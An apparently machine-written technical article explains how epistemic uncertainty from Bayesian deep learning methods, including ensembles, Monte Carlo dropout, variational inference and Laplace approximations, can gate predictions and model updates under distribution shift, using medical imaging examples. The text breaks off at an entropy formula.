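# Epistemic uncertainty from Bayesian deep learning as a gate on model updates and deployment

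## What epistemic uncertainty is and which decisions it could gate

A neural network trained to classify images returns an answer for every image, including images unlike any in its training data. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about that answer due to limited knowledge. Several different models can fit the training data, and they may disagree about the new image. Bayesian deep learning methods estimate this doubt by using many plausible versions of a network, rather than the single version that ordinary deep learning keeps. An operator can use the estimate as a gate, which is a rule that lets a prediction, a model or an update through only if a measured quantity passes a threshold.

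### A change of scanner

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam et al., 2018) describes a referral system trained on scans from one of two common makes of retinal scanner used at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network labels the tissues in the three-dimensional scan, and a second uses that tissue map to recommend how urgently a specialist should see the patient. On 997 new patients scanned with the familiar device, 5.5% of the recommendations were wrong, about as good as the two best of eight human experts. On 116 patients scanned with the other make, 46.6% were wrong. The retina looked different in these scans, and the first network labelled parts of the picture as extra layers.

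The team had trained five copies of the first network, which produced strongly different tissue maps on the unfamiliar scans. After the team added 152 scans from the second device to the training set and retrained only the first network, the error rate on that device fell to 3.4%. In the scan that the paper shows before and after retraining, the five new maps agreed on most structures and differed in one thin region at the back of the retina, where the image itself is ambiguous.

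The disagreement that went away after retraining on 152 scans was epistemic, because it arose from the networks not having seen enough scans from the new device. The remaining uncertainty was aleatoric, which means it came from noise or ambiguity in the data and would not shrink with more data of the same kind. It took retraining to tell the two apart, because each network had to choose one tissue label per point and could disagree with the others for either reason. De Fauw and colleagues suggested that the five maps could be used for automated quality control, but they did not test them as a gate. A hospital that adopted a model trained on another manufacturer's scanner would face the same shortage of training scans from its own device, as well as any differences between its patients and those at Moorfields.

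The usual shorthand, that data reduce epistemic but never aleatoric uncertainty, has exceptions on both counts. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something extra about each case can shrink aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the Moorfields experts made better referrals when they also had a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks with more of the same data. The proof uses a hidden fact that affects the answers only in a region where no training data fall. No number of further training examples from outside that region gives any information about the fact, but one noise-free observation from inside it is enough to determine it. If a small share of the ordinary data does come from that region, the uncertainty shrinks, but the number of examples needed is inversely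 proportional to the share. By the same reasoning, thousands more scans from the first device would probably have done little to reduce epistemic uncertainty about scans from the second.

Researchers also disagree about the definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case in which only two models remain possible and they are certain of opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. The disagreement definition is more useful for a gate on predictions, because an operator would want to catch two confident and opposite answers. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the split into two kinds of uncertainty as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

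### The averaged prediction

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over settings. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution chosen before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, the distribution over weights $w$ once the training data $D$ have been taken into account. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then an average over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

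$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose two settings are equally probable. If each gives a 50% chance of disease, the average is 50%. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is again 50%, but the uncertainty is now mostly epistemic, because learning which setting is right would nearly remove it. A gate on epistemic uncertainty therefore has to use the spread of the individual predictions, usually measured by variance or mutual information, as well as their average. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practical methods approximate it with a handful of samples or separately trained networks.

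Models that fit the training data equally well can disagree elsewhere because the data constrain them only where there are data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Many solutions satisfy the system, and which one is chosen depends on something arbitrary, which in deep learning can be the random initialisation. For example, one network might recognise a tissue boundary by its brightness and another by its grain. Both cues work on the scanner that produced the training images, so no test on that scanner can distinguish the networks. On a scanner with a different grain, their predictions differ.

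The team tested this with ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random start of their final training stage. The classifiers' scores varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The small sample of 287 images would not explain all of the extra variation. The team also trained 50 copies of a standard photo classifier. Pairs of copies gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary test photographs and on 50.9% of photographs from a set that showed the same classes of object but was collected differently.

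The Bayesian treatment is older than deep learning. David MacKay published a practical framework for small networks in 1992, and Radford Neal extended it in 1995 with a more exact but computationally demanding sampling method. Neither method was widely adopted as networks grew. Around 2015 Yarin Gal, then at Cambridge, revived the approach for practical reasons. A standard classifier converts its scores into probabilities, and far from the training data it can assign a probability near 1 to an answer the data doesn't support. Gal argued that a network used in medicine or driving should signal when it is uncertain, so that a person can step in. He also showed that engineers could get this signal from existing networks by leaving on the random noise used in training when making predictions.

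### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Three kinds matter, and epistemic uncertainty responds to them differently.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. A new scanner is the standard example. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports on a model that recognises how a laboratory prepared a tissue sample. Its accuracy was 89% on slides from its home scanner, 81% on slides from a different scanner by the same maker, and 56% and 50% on slides from scanners by two other makers. The slides also came from different institutions, so the scanner may not explain the whole drop. The model was built on UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images, but such pretraining does not remove the problem.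 *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared five such networks. For four of them, a plot of the internal representations showed slides grouped by scanner rather than by specimen. UNI looked like the exception on the plot, but numerical measures showed that it also benefited from a correction for scanner effects.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the typical appearance of each class stays the same. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied 460 liver scans from three scanners. Cirrhosis made up 38% of the examinations on one scanner and 61% on another. The images differed too, so label shift was mixed with covariate shift, as it probably is in most hospitals. Pure label shift changes only the proportions of familiar images, so average uncertainty can rise or fall because hard cases have become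 more or less common.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. Suppose a new treatment means that patients whom doctors used to monitor now need urgent referral. The scans look the same as before, so the model's predictions and uncertainty stay the same, but more of its recommendations are wrong. No uncertainty estimate computed from the scans alone can detect this change.

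In the strict sense, an out-of-distribution input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, such as a photograph of a cat given to a classifier of dog breeds. Every class the model can choose is wrong, so the useful response is high uncertainty. Many authors use the term more loosely for any input far from the training data.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right: of all predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, define it by sorting $N$ predictions into $S$ groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence in each:

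$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

A group with 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy contributes a gap of 0.1, weighted by its share of the predictions. The result depends partly on where the group boundaries fall. The Brier score avoids grouping. For each case it takes the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, averaged over the $K$ classes:

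$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\bigr)^2$$

With two classes, a 90% prediction scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and only the true probabilities minimise the expected score. ECE lacks this property. As Ovadia and colleagues note, a model that ignores the image and always returns the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish one image from another.

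Such a model would also be useless as a gate, since every prediction would carry the same uncertainty. A gate first needs wrong answers to get higher uncertainty than right ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUROC for a chest X-ray classifier. Ranking predictions by the classifier's own confidence gave 0.74. Adding an epistemic estimate from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, raised it to 0.77. The gain is real but small, and the test images came from the same hospital as the training images.

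Ranking can still work after a data shift that makes a fixed threshold unusable. If every uncertainty value doubles on a new scanner, the order is unchanged, but a threshold chosen on the old scanner now defers far too many cases. The liver study shows the same effect with a disease-risk score instead of uncertainty. On one scanner excluded from training, the network still ranked patients by severity better than chance, but at the default cutoff of 0.5 its accuracy for cirrhosis was 39.1%, no better than declaring every patient free of it. Tuning the cutoff on labelled cases from that scanner raised accuracy to 73.9%. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of work on Alzheimer's disease, also warns against assuming that one uncertainty threshold carries over between settings.

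A gate that must work under shift needs both a good ranking of cases by uncertainty and a scale that keeps its meaning. Always deferring the most uncertain tenth of cases relies only on the ranking, and it fails when the error rate jumps. At Moorfields, 54 of the 116 referrals on the second scanner were wrong. Even with a perfect ranking, deferring 12 cases would have left 42 errors among the remaining 104.

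### Four decisions

The kind of uncertainty that is useful depends on the decision the operator is about to make. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from that decision and the loss from each possible mistake. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, calculated from the model's own probabilities. The paper stresses that this does not measure the model's accuracy, since those probabilities may be wrong. Operators of a deployed model repeatedly face four decisions.

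| Decision | What it needs to know | Labels at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or defer one prediction | Whether this answer is likelier to be wrong than most | None for this input; older labelled cases can set the threshold |
| Keep or retrain a deployed model | Whether errors have become more common, and whether new data would help | Few, and late |
| Choose data for refinement | Which unlabelled inputs would most improve predictions on the cases ahead | None for the candidates; the operator is deciding which to buy |
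| Release or reject an updated model | Whether the new version errs less than the old one on every kind of input it will serve | Yes, if the operator pays for a fresh test set |

The most direct use is deferral, which passes an input to a person or a fallback system. Hauke and colleagues had an AI agent either commit to an X-ray classifier's findings or escalate them, for instance to a second reading by a radiologist. On the less reliable half of the findings, the agent committed to a wrong call 8.5% of the time when it received the raw probabilities and uncertainties, and 2.7% of the time when it received a simple warning flag computed from the same numbers. With the flag, the agent also escalated 84% of those findings instead of 66%, which meant more work for people.

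The choice between keeping and retraining a model concerns a stream of cases, and the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters here. Retraining on new scans can fix errors caused by an unfamiliar device, but not those caused by ambiguous images. Labels rarely arrive in time to settle whether to retrain. At Moorfields, for example, the correct referral became known only from each patient's later records.

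Labelling is also most of the work in refining a model. Experts had to outline tissues by hand on 527 image slices from the 152 scans used to repair the Moorfields system. For a third make of scanner, six scans labelled this way cut the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%. If a few well-chosen examples can help this much, a method for finding them among thousands of unlabelled scans would be useful, and high epistemic uncertainty is a natural criterion.

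Releasing an update is the one decision for which an operator can usually measure errors directly, so uncertainty estimates are useful there only if they add something to that measurement. The measurement can still mislead. The 3.4% error rate at Moorfields came from four errors in 116 patients, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 1% to 9%. The composition of the test matters as much as its size. Pritha and colleagues found that a software error had blanked out the liver in 115 of their 460 examinations. One of their models reached an AUROC of 0.726 for cirrhosis on the third scanner when training included cases from all three, but 0.171, far worse than chance, when training left that scanner out. Most of the blanked examinations from the first two scanners were cirrhotic and none from the third were, so a model could learn that a blank meant disease. Only testing on a scanner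 excluded from training exposed this. Simulated shifts are easier to obtain than data from a new scanner, but in mammography, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that classical stress tests suggested minimal degradation where real scanner changes caused substantial drops in performance. Tests on synthetic images made to imitate each scanner predicted the direction of the change in 96% of combinations of model and scanner, but also understated its size.

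## How neural networks estimate epistemic uncertainty

An operator who gates any of these decisions on epistemic uncertainty needs several networks that all fit the training data and a measure of how much their predictions differ. Sampling from the posterior would produce such networks in the right proportions, but each practical approximation leaves out part of the uncertainty.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

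Bayes' rule defines the posterior as a fraction:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

The top of the fraction is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights. A computer runs the network over the training data, multiplies the probabilities the network assigns to the correct answers, and multiplies the result by the prior. The bottom is the sum of this quantity over every possible setting. Trying only ten values per weight would take 100 runs for a network with two weights and $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ runs for a network with a million.

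Some models have a formula that avoids this sum. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian, and a few matrix operations give its mean and spread. Neural networks have no such formula because they have too many weights and their functional form does not allow exact integration, as Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) explain in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*.

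The possible settings of a network's weights can be pictured as a landscape, where the height of each point shows how badly that setting fits the data and the prior. Good networks lie in the valleys, and a large network has many valleys separated by high ridges. The networks that find tissue boundaries by brightness could lie in one valley and those that use grain in another. Moving around inside the first valley gives networks that use brightness in slightly different ways, but none that use grain. On a scanner that changes the brightness, these networks could all make the same mistake.

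In statistical terms, each valley in the loss landscape corresponds to a peak, or mode, of the posterior. A single-mode approximation covers one valley, while a multi-mode approximation covers several. The number of valleys matters less than whether their networks make different predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, gives a new point in the landscape but exactly the same predictions.

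### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Researchers use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampling method that Neal applied to small networks in 1995, as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. It explores the loss landscape like a ball rolling without friction. The algorithm gives the ball a random push from the current weights, simulates its path in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. It then accepts or rejects that point using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. The random pushes carry the ball uphill as well as down, and over a long enough run, the number of samples from each region becomes proportional to its posterior probability. To make a prediction, the operator runs the new input through all the sampled networks and averages the results.

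The method does not need $p(D)$, because the path depends only on the slope of the landscape and the acceptance rule only on differences in height. However, each small step requires the slope over the whole training set, while ordinary training estimates it from a small batch. A run of practical length may also fail to cross the highest ridges. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such sampling as very computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings. They also report that large runs on modern networks, published in 2021, confirmed that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from the sampled posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a related method from 2011 that requires less computation, adds carefully scaled noise to ordinary training updates so that the weights keep moving instead of settling.

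### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the sampling problem into an optimisation problem. The engineer chooses a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\bigr]$$

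Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over weights drawn from $q$. The expression still contains the unknown posterior. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(w \mid D)$ equals $\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$. Substituting this and rearranging, as Kirsch (2024) does in the lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty*, leads to

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\bigr]$$

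The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound must lower the last term by the same amount. This brings $q$ closer to the posterior without computing $p(D)$. The bound gets its name because the last term is never negative, so the bound never exceeds the log of the evidence, $p(D)$. The first part of the bound rewards weights that fit the training data, and the second penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior.

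Blundell and colleagues turned this into a practical algorithm, Bayes by Backprop. It gives each weight its own Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats the weights as independent of one another. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set each weight to $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run the network on a batch of training data and estimate the bound from these weights.
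4. Use backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, to adjust every $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

The randomness enters only through $\varepsilon$, so the bound is a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and backpropagation already computes the gradient with respect to the weights. Weights that strongly affect the fit tend to get a small $\sigma$, while the others stay closer to the prior. The team used a prior that mixed a narrow and a wide Gaussian. Adjusting the prior during training made results worse because the prior quickly adapted to the poor initial weights.

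At prediction time, the operator samples several full sets of weights and averages the resulting predictions. The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one and requires training with the new objective.

Treating the weights as independent can hide most of the uncertainty about a new scanner. Suppose a linear model scores a scan as $w_1 \times \text{brightness} + w_2 \times \text{grain}$, and the two cues always rose and fell together in the training data. The data then determine the sum of the weights but barely constrain their difference, and predictions for a scanner that raises brightness and lowers grain depend on that difference. If each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.95, the variance of $w_1 - w_2$ is 3.9. The closest independent Gaussians, by the KL divergence above, give each weight a variance of $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. The variance of the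 difference becomes 0.195, a twentieth of the correct value.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, describe this underestimation as a known weakness of independent Gaussians. Recording the dependence between every pair of weights would fix it, but for a million weights the table would have a trillion entries. Their compromise records a variance for each weight plus a small number of directions in which the weights vary together. A single Gaussian of this kind still usually shrinks into one valley instead of stretching across two, because the KL divergence heavily penalises probability placed on the ridge between them. Mixtures of Gaussians can cover more valleys but require more computation.

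### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not come to rely on particular combinations of them. Engineers normally switch all the units back on for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on, running the same input $T$ times, and using the average output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. For a numerical output, where pass $t$ gives $\hat{y}_t$, the estimate is

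$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \bar{y}^{\,2}$$

The constant $\tau^{-1}$ allows for noise in the data, and the remaining terms are the variance across passes, which is the epistemic part.

Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so random dropout defines a distribution $q$ over weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that, for networks with dropout before every weight layer, ordinary dropout training with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) approximately maximises the evidence lower bound for $q$. The underlying model is a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes, each a probability distribution over functions. On this Bayesian reading, networks trained this way already contained an approximate posterior over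 their weights.

The extra computation happens at prediction time. The $T$ passes can run at once on parallel hardware and take no longer than one pass, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that devices with limited resources may not be able to run them in parallel.

Critics object first that the spread of dropout predictions does not respond to the amount of data as a posterior would. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that duplicating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A posterior would narrow, because it would treat the repeats as new observations. The dropout distribution stays the same because training minimises the average loss, which duplication does not alter, and the engineer fixes the dropout rate in advance. Osband and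 his colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived, and later variants of dropout tune the rate from the data.

Le Folgoc and colleagues object to the shape of dropout's distribution. In their test model with ten weights, dropout can produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ networks. None of these matched the true model, so the true model had a probability of zero. All 1,024 came from one trained setting with different weights set to zero, and they argue that the apparent variety is an artefact of the method. The finite number of networks is a less serious problem, since an ensemble of five networks is also finite, than the fact that random deletion, rather than the data, determines which alternatives the distribution includes.

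Epistemic uncertainty should grow where training data are missing. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tested this by fitting models to a known curve after removing all training points from the middle of its range. A Gaussian process and a small Bayesian network, sampled with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, both became more uncertain in the gap. The dropout network's uncertainty stayed nearly flat there and sometimes fell below its level among the training points. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in the empty region, but its uncertainty did not increase.

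These were small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units in the first test, and the team calls for further experiments before anyone rejects the method. Gal and Ghahramani had reported better behaviour from a network with five hidden layers and 1,024 hidden units, trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far from the data, the network's prediction was implausible, but the spread around that prediction showed that it was uncertain. When they changed the function that the units apply to their inputs, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible. Nemani and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, also found that dropout uncertainty was unstable when they varied the dropout rate, the length of training or the size of the network. The method consistently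 had difficulty detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

Dropout can still help rank familiar cases, as in the X-ray study by Hauke and colleagues. An operator who wants it to flag an unfamiliar scanner would first need to test it on data outside the training set.

### Deep ensembles

Djupskås and colleagues recovered much of the missing uncertainty by combining dropout networks trained from different random starts. The starts led to similar curves near the data and different curves in the gap. Deep ensembles rely on this effect alone. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe:

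1. Give $M$ copies of the same network different random starting weights. The recommended default is five copies.
2. Train each copy separately on the full training set, in a different random order, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.
3. Average the predicted probabilities, and measure how far the copies differ.

The original recipe also included an optional step that trains each network on slightly altered inputs, chosen to increase its loss. For numerical predictions, each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. If $\mu_*$ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

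$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term is the average of the networks' noise estimates, and the second is how much the networks' predictions disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that disagreement alone gave worse uncertainty estimates than both terms together on a test curve with 20 training points.

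Older ensembles often trained each member on a different random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contained only about 63% of the distinct examples. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" reports that this sampling hurt performance, and that random initial weights and random ordering of the training data made the networks different enough.

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and $M$ times as much storage. Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five networks. Following a 2020 analysis by Stanislav Fort and colleagues, they explain the strong results of ensembles by the shape of the loss landscape. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to end in different valleys, whereas dropout and the usual variational methods stay in one. An ensemble may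 therefore contain both the brightness networks and the grain networks, but this isn't guaranteed, because every network may learn the same easy cue.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the family is right and spreads probability over the candidates until the data identify it. An ensemble combines models to make a better one, which can help even if none of them is right. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Wilson and Izmailov (2020) with a different view, that averaging over several good valleys in the loss approximates the posterior integral, so an ensemble comes closer to the Bayesian prediction than a detailed description of a single valley does. They also cite later work that made this connection more rigorous.

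The ordinary ensemble recipe does not weight each valley of the loss surface by its posterior probability. All members count equally, and the share of starts that end in a valley need not match that valley's share of the posterior. The recipe also has no explicit prior. Osband and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has never received a reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, so the members agree even about situations the agent has never met.

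One variant of the deep ensemble gives each member a second network with fixed random weights and trains the member so that the sum of the two networks' outputs fits a noisy copy of the data. These sums agree near the training data but can differ elsewhere because each member has a different fixed network. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, each member is an exact sample from the posterior. The match is only approximate for deep networks, but the linear result shows that ordinary ensembles lack added noise in the data and a random draw from the prior.

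### What ensemble disagreement measures

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) explains ensembles from a frequentist perspective. Frequentist statistics treats the right model as fixed and measures uncertainty by how much the result would vary if the procedure were repeated on newly collected data. The bootstrap imitates collecting new data by giving the existing examples random weights and training again. A neural network's result also depends on the random seed, which controls the network's starting weights and the order of the examples.

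They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. This uses entropy, $H$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p]\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p)\bigr]$$

Under standard assumptions, they proved that the ratio of the Bayesian value to the bootstrap estimate approaches 1 as the training set grows. Both shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. They then split the bootstrap estimate exactly into two parts:

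$$I_{\text{bootstrap}} = I_{\text{resampling}} + I_{\text{seeds}}$$

The resampling part is how much predictions differ between reweighted datasets after averaging over seeds. The seeds part is the average disagreement between networks trained on the same dataset with different seeds. Members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement can reflect only the seeds part.

Jain and Bates measured both the part of the uncertainty that comes from random seeds and the part that comes from resampling the data. They made 25 reweighted versions of each dataset and trained 25 networks on each version, except for the largest dataset, where they made ten versions and trained ten networks on each. The seeds part was larger in all four tasks. The resampling part was 11% as large as the seeds part for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs), 30% for ImageNet (a much larger photo collection),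 37% for news articles and 66% for skin lesions. The estimate from an ordinary ensemble was 84% to 98% of the seeds part and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

These averages imply that an ordinary ensemble captured about 88% of the full bootstrap estimate for CIFAR-10, but only about half for skin lesions. The skin-lesion task had 900 training images, but the size of the dataset may not explain the whole difference. The task also trained only a small network on top of a fixed pretrained one, which left less for the random seed to change. Small datasets and fixed pretrained networks are both common in hospitals, where an ensemble's disagreement could be well below the full epistemic uncertainty.

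An ensemble of logistic regression models can miss epistemic uncertainty entirely, even when trained on only a handful of examples. Logistic regression usually has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any starting point, so all the members would be identical. Jain and Bates illustrated their method with logistic regression, and both posterior sampling and the bootstrap showed clear epistemic uncertainty in it. Ensembles of deep networks work because deep networks have many solutions, and randomness in training happens to lead to different ones.

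The link to Bayesian uncertainty assumes that the model family contains the true model and that the data could determine its weights uniquely. The paper calls these assumptions tenuous for deep networks. It also suggests that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. That advice suits inputs like the training data, where extra members average out random differences between training runs. It does not extend to a new scanner, because extra members trained on the old scanner's data would contain no information about the new one.

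### Cheaper approximations

Several methods are designed to avoid training five networks. One approach is to share most of the weights between members, but this can remove the differences that make an ensemble useful. BatchEnsemble gives every member the same weight matrices and rescales them with a few numbers specific to each member. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding that BatchEnsemble's members behave almost identically and that it detects out-of-distribution inputs poorly.

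The Laplace approximation needs no new training. It starts from a finished network, whose weights $w^*$ lie at the bottom of a valley if training has converged. The slope there is zero, so the curvature gives the best simple description of the valley's shape:

$$-\log p(w \mid D) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H_* (w - w^*)$$

The matrix $H_*$ holds the second derivatives at $w^*$. The right side is the formula for a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H_*^{-1}$. The Gaussian is narrow in steep directions, where a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, and wide in flat ones. The approximation can be wrong if the valley bends or flattens farther from $w^*$, and Kirsch warns that it may underestimate uncertainty when the posterior has several modes.

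The full matrix has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, so engineers often apply the method to the last layer alone. A last layer that turns 512 features into ten class scores has 5,130 weights and biases, and its matrix fits easily in memory. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that even applying the method to only this layer reduces overconfidence. However, this approach treats the features from the earlier layers as certain. It would detect a failure like the one at Moorfields only if those features also looked unusual.

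Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. The weights keep moving around a region of low loss at that stage because each small batch of data pulls them in a slightly different direction. The operator draws weights from the Gaussian at prediction time. SWAG needs only one training run, with a modified schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, but its samples all come from one low-loss region. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure from several starting points and combines the results, which closes much of the gap with deep ensembles but requires training several networks again.

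Variational Bayesian last layers apply variational inference to the final layer only. The layer's form lets the average over its weights be computed analytically, so one forward pass gives both a prediction and an uncertainty estimate without sampling. Like the last-layer Laplace method, they leave out uncertainty about the features learned by earlier layers.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) also uses a single pass, but it changes the earlier layers as well. An ordinary network can map an unfamiliar image to almost the same features as a familiar one, and a method that uses only the features could not then tell them apart. SNGP limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, which helps the network keep very different images far apart in feature space. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from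 the training examples. Gillis and Trappenberg rate it among the strongest single-network methods. Related methods measure how densely the training examples fill the region of feature space around a new input, and their reliability depends on the architecture and training details.

Distance from the training data is only a proxy for disagreement. Osband and colleagues show with a linear model that the density of past inputs can be a poor guide to uncertainty about the answer. A large step in a direction the data cover well can be safer than a small step in a direction they do not. SNGP and its relatives also cannot represent two valleys that give different answers for the same input.

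### Costs and blind spots

In the table, 1 means one ordinary training run or one pass through a single network. $S$ is the number of samples or passes, and $M$ is the number of ensemble members. Most of the compute figures follow the comparison by Gillis and Trappenberg.

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Changes to an existing model | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Very high | $S$ | Replace training with sampling and store many networks | Valleys that a finite run does not reach |
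| Variational inference with independent Gaussians | About 2 | $S$ | Retrain with a mean and a spread for every weight | Dependence between weights; other valleys |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $S$ | None if the network already uses dropout | Spread may not grow away from the data; other valleys |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | Keep the design and train more copies | Variation due to limited data; mistakes that all members share |
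| Last-layer Laplace | One calculation after training | About 1 | None to the trained weights | Doubt about the features; other valleys |
| SWAG | About 1 | $S$ | Change the learning-rate schedule and record weights late in training | Other valleys |
| Variational Bayesian last layer | About 1 | 1 | Replace the last layer and train it with a new objective | Doubt about the features; other valleys |
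| SNGP | 1, plus the limits on each layer | 1 | Replace the last layer, limit the others and retrain | Conflicting answers from different valleys |

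## From disagreement to a decision on one input

An ensemble, a set of posterior samples and repeated dropout passes all give several predictions for the same input. A gate compares one number with a threshold, so an operator has to reduce those predictions to a single score and set the highest acceptable score.

### Five networks and one scan

For classification, the usual scores come from entropy. For a prediction $p$, measured in bits, it is

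$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

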